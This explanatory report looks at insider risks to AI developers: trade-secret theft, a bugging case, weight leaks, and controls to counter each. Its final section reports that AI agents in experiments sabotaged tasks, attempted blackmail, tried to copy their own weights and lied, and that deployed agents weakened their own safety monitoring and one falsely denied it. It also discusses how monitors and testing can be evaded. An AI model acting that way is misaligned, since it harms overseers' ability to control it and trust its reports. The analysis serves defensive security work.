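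Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

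Several of the controls proposed for model weights would have done little to stop Ding. A background check in 2019 would have come three years before the thefts began. A limit on outgoing data wouldn't have helped either, because Ding took too little data. At a generous 100 kilobytes per page, 2,000 pages come to 200 megabytes, which would take just over three minutes to send at one megabyte per second. Ding spread his uploads over eleven months.

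The control most likely to have stopped him is a block on moving confidential documents to any personal account, including one on the company's own cloud service. Need-to-know limits might have reduced what he could take, depending on how much of it his job required.

Repeated screening would also have had a fair chance of catching Ding. The SL5 draft calls for rescreening even ordinary staff every 18 months, so at least one screening would have fallen between his first upload and his resignation. He hid his Chinese affiliations from Google and would presumably have left them off the form. But an investigator can more easily check whether someone is running another company, especially one seeking investors, than whether that person is loyal.

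### The recorder at OpenAI

The second case is still an accusation. On 9 October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on 30 September. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The complaint says security cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates and that he had no authority to enter it.

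On 5 October, investigators allegedly found a second device in an unattended bag, according to *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors have since described a larger collection, saying that Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about possible trade secrets. Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026) quotes that account from CNBC, along with a defence motion that says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors also say he uploaded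 files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents.

Alfozan faces a single charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty in November, and his trial is due to start in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

Much of the argument so far has been about whether Alfozan would flee. Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October, after prosecutors said that Alfozan had been days from flying to Saudi Arabia and that a Saudi military official had paid for his family's tickets after the arrest. His lawyers replied that he had booked the original trip more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for his paternity leave (both accounts are in Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*).

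On 24 November, Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). By 3 December, prosecutors had asked a judge to return Alfozan to jail. His lawyer says he is complying with the terms of his release (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

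Encrypting weights and requiring approval for transfers don't protect conversations. If the allegations are true, a door that opened only for people invited to the meeting would probably have prevented the recording in that room, and frequent searches would have shortened it. Finding a hidden device within two days is quick, but if the recordings run throughout September, they began weeks before anyone noticed.

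Rules based on nationality would not have fitted this case well either. Alfozan has been a permanent resident since 2020 and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November. American export rules treat permanent residents much like citizens, so OpenAI would not have needed a licence to show him controlled technology.

### Two leaks by trusted recipients

Meta announced its LLaMA language models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about two weeks, someone had posted the weights on a public forum. The source was presumably a researcher Meta had approved, or someone who got a copy from an approved researcher.

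The Mistral leak is better explained. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a compressed language model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. A watermark is a hidden mark that can help trace a leak. It may deter a careful recipient from leaking a model, but it can't undo a leak.

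Both developers had handed over weights that the recipients could copy. Vetting the recipients would not have made this safe for long, because the risks add up. If each of 100 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

Hosting the model and letting recipients query it would have prevented both leaks. Customers who need the model on their own machines could receive encrypted weights that only approved chips can unlock, but researchers who want to study the model's internals need fewer restrictions. Meta probably lost little from the leak, since it released the next version, Llama 2, for free download that July. A company couldn't count on such a mild outcome with a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon.

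### Has an employee stolen frontier weights?

As of early December 2026, no employee is publicly known to have stolen frontier model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no confirmed theft by anyone a year earlier. By OpenAI's own account, nobody took weights in the recorder case, and prosecutors have not alleged otherwise.

This could mean that the controls work, that few employees have tried, or that nobody has noticed. Secrecy and delay make it hard to tell which. In Ding's case, about 22 months passed between the first upload and the public indictment. With the same delay, a theft of weights in February 2025 would only be becoming public now.

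The two employee cases also suggest that knowledge is at least as tempting a target as weights. Ding took documents, and prosecutors accuse Alfozan of recording conversations. Documents and recordings are smaller than a set of weights and easier to turn into a job or a company. A handling regime meant to prevent mass harm should still put weights and dangerous data first, because a network card design can't help anyone make a virus. But a company that protected only its weights would leave exposed what insiders are known to have taken.

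### What the controls leave

The table rates seven kinds of insider, assuming a company has built all the controls described so far. No company has shown that it has. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has measured how well most of these controls work. The last column covers small dangerous datasets as well as research methods.

| Insider | Controls that help most | Protection of weights | Protection of small files and methods |
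| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Custodian acting alone | Two-person approval; chips that decrypt weights internally | Good | Partial |
| Colluding pair | Approvers drawn at random from a large group; outside audits | Partial | Poor |
| Person under coercion | Two-person approval; a safe way to give up access | Partial | Poor |
| Executive who can waive rules | Approval of waivers by someone the executive can't dismiss | Poor to partial | Poor |
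| Supplier or administrator | Encryption; proof of approved software; two-person approval of system changes | Partial | Partial |
| Leaver | Same-day removal of access; review of past transfers | Good | Poor |
| Honest employee who makes a mistake | Automatic labels; blocked transfers | Good | Partial |

**Custodians.** Every employer needs a few custodians, but not all of them need to see the decrypted weights. With suitable chips, a custodian can approve, start and repair the machines while the weights stay readable only inside the processor. Until those chips are available, a company depends more heavily on the second approver reading the requests. A company should most avoid the arrangement Bruce Ivins had, in which he was the sole custodian of his flask and kept its log himself.

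**Colluding pairs.** Restricting access to fewer custodians makes it more likely that a dishonest custodian's request will go to an accomplice. If a company has *n* custodians and picks another one at random to approve each request, a dishonest custodian with one accomplice has a 1 in (*n* − 1) chance of getting that accomplice. With 200 custodians, the chance is about 0.5%. With eight, roughly the minimum for one site under the SL5 draft, it is 14%. The small group is still better overall, because it is easier to vet and contains fewer possible thieves. The draft requires only one of the two approvers to be a custodian, so a company can draw the other from a larger group of vetted staff who can refuse a transfer but can't read the weights. Each approval would still record both accomplices' names, which would help investigators identify them but wouldn't recover the stolen weights.

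**People under coercion.** A foreign intelligence service might threaten the family of an engineer who has passed every check and has no wish to steal anything. Screening for disloyalty won't identify this engineer. Requiring a second person's approval makes the threat less useful, because the engineer can't deliver the weights alone and has a believable reason to refuse.

The Department of Energy takes nuclear staff off sensitive work as a precaution, a practice worth borrowing. An AI company could go further and let handlers suspend their own access at any time, on full pay and with no questions from their manager. Someone who expects to lose their job for reporting a threat has a strong reason to hide the threat. Foreign-born staff with relatives abroad may need this option most, and excluding them from the work would punish them for someone else's crime.

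**Executives.** The other controls depend on the company's leaders wanting them to work. A chief executive who wants to give a partner the weights before a deadline may not need to steal them, because the security team reports to the chief executive. Technical controls help somewhat, since the key server can require two approvals regardless of the requester's rank. But an executive can order staff to change the server's rules, or replace anyone who objects.

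Real emergencies happen, so banning waivers would be unrealistic, but a company could require each waiver to be in writing, to expire within days and to go to the board and the outside auditor at once. If companies had to tell the government when their head of weight security leaves, as select agent laboratories must for their Responsible Official, it would be harder to remove that person quietly. Anthropic has recommended that some developers guard against even a malicious chief executive, but the recommendation isn't binding.

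**Suppliers and administrators.** The employee whom Mensch blamed for the Mistral leak worked for a customer, so Mistral's own vetting could not have covered them. Cloud providers, chip makers and repair firms raise the same problem. A contract can require a supplier to screen its staff, but the AI company can't easily check whether it does. The company can trust the supplier less if it encrypts the weights and requires proof that the machines are running approved software, but it still has to trust the chip maker.

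Administrators inside the company are a related risk. Someone who maintains the approval system may never need to open the weights, yet one change to that system could affect every file. Changing the controls should therefore require at least as much approval as copying the weights.

Departing employees can't memorise a trillion weights, so ending their access on the day they give notice protects the weights fairly well, provided they haven't already taken a copy. In Ding's case, the documents had been in his own account for months by the time he resigned. When someone with sensitive access leaves, the company should review their transfers from at least the past year.

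No comparable control works for methods, because a former researcher can explain them to a new employer from memory, perhaps without realizing they were secret. Compartments limit how many techniques each employee learns, but a company will probably have to accept that most of its methods will leak.

**Honest mistakes.** Mistakes are probably the most common insider problem, judging by the clerical errors behind most reported losses of select agents. They are also the easiest to control, because an honest employee doesn't try to get round a block. A system that prevents weights from being sent to unapproved machines works even if the sender hasn't read the rules. Small files are harder to control, because a ten-megabyte table of virus measurements fits in an email, and a filter can't stop the email unless it recognises the table.

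### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer, such as writing code or running experiments, with some freedom to choose the steps. It needs accounts and permissions to do this, much as an employee does. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that such agents already meet the usual definition of an insider. The paper comes mainly from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and concerns US government agencies and contractors, but much of its reasoning also applies to AI companies.

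Under the definition, an insider has authorised access to information, systems or people, and takes actions that can do damage, "wittingly or unwittingly". It is easy to show that models have authorised access, since the US military now runs them on classified networks and more than 1.3 million people have used its general AI platform. Because the definition doesn't require malice, nobody has to settle whether a model has intentions before treating it as a risk.

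For the second part, Pistillo and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which models have sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail, leaked information, tried to copy their own weights and lied about what they had done. They concede that models that do these things in tests designed to provoke them will not necessarily do them at work. They add that models with no misaligned goal can still expose information through ordinary mistakes.

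Most official insider programmes would miss all this because their rules define an insider as a person or as personnel. The paper calls this a coverage gap and says models may pose a higher risk than people, because programmes for people are already running.

The SL5 draft takes a similar view of AI companies. It counts misaligned models among the threats to the weights and keeps their code outside the weight enclave.

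The concern became less hypothetical in 2026. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested the cause might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. For a handling rule, the effect matters more than the cause, because weakened monitoring also makes it harder for a company to notice a theft by a person.

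The paper calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That is a fair description of the damage an insider can do, but it is misleading about the remedies, because some personnel rules work better on agents than on employees and others fail on agents.

**Limited access** carries over well to AI agents. A company can give an agent access to one folder for one task and withdraw it when the task ends, which would be tedious to do repeatedly for a person. Most agents need to run experiments on a model but don't need to read its weights as a file, so they can use the same restricted interfaces as most staff. A cap on outgoing data works the same way whether a person or an agent tries to send the weights.

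**Separate approval** carries over if the approver is independent, which a second copy of the same model is not. If an agent proposes a harmful action in 1 task in 1,000 and an independent reviewer misses 1 in 1,000 of those, one harmful action gets through per million tasks. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model and shares the error half the time, a harmful action gets through in about 1 task in 2,000. A different model is a better reviewer, but both approvers should be human when the request is to copy the weights.

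People can't review every request, though. If 500 agents each made 20 requests a day and a person spent two minutes on each, the reviews would take more than 330 hours a day, or full-time work for about 42 people. Reviewers would soon approve many of the requests unread. The company has to restrict the agents' access first, so that only a few requests need human approval.

**Logging** may work better for agents than for people, because everything an agent does passes through a computer that can record it. A person can describe a method to a friend or hide a recorder in a meeting room without leaving an entry in any log. The agent must not have permission to change the system that holds the record, as OpenAI's monitoring incidents suggest. Each entry should also name the person who assigned the task. Otherwise, a dishonest employee could use an agent to take files and leave only the agent's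 name in the log.

**Background checks** do not work on AI models, which have no criminal record, former employers or foreign bank accounts. Pistillo and colleagues propose adversarial testing instead, in conditions like those of the model's actual job. One advantage over vetting people is that a company can put the same model through thousands of test situations. If the model behaves well in all of 3,000 tests, the company can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.1% of similar cases. A model that does 100,000 tasks a day could still misbehave in up to about 100 of them. The tests are even less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

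A model's test results apply only to the version tested. An employee who passed a check last year is still the same person, but a developer may have replaced a model several times since then. Each new version should have no sensitive access until it passes the tests itself.

Very few of a company's employees would steal, and most of their colleagues would stop or report them. But if the company uses 5,000 copies of one model, a flaw in the model's training is likely to be present in every copy, so the company can't rely on the other copies to stop or report a theft. If it finds the flaw in one copy, though, it can suspend all of them within minutes.

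**Legal deterrence** fails most completely against AI agents. A prison sentence, even one as short as Ding's, might deter another engineer, but an agent has no career, savings or liberty to lose, and there is no good evidence that threatening it with punishment would make it safer. The law can still put pressure on the company that gave the agent its permissions, but only if the company's duties cover damage caused by software as well as by staff.

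Pistillo and colleagues would add continuous monitoring that can block actions as well as report them, and controls that limit the damage if a model evades both tests and monitors. They also want each organisation to decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from sensitive access. A company that waits until an incident may be reluctant to suspend an agent that does much of its work.
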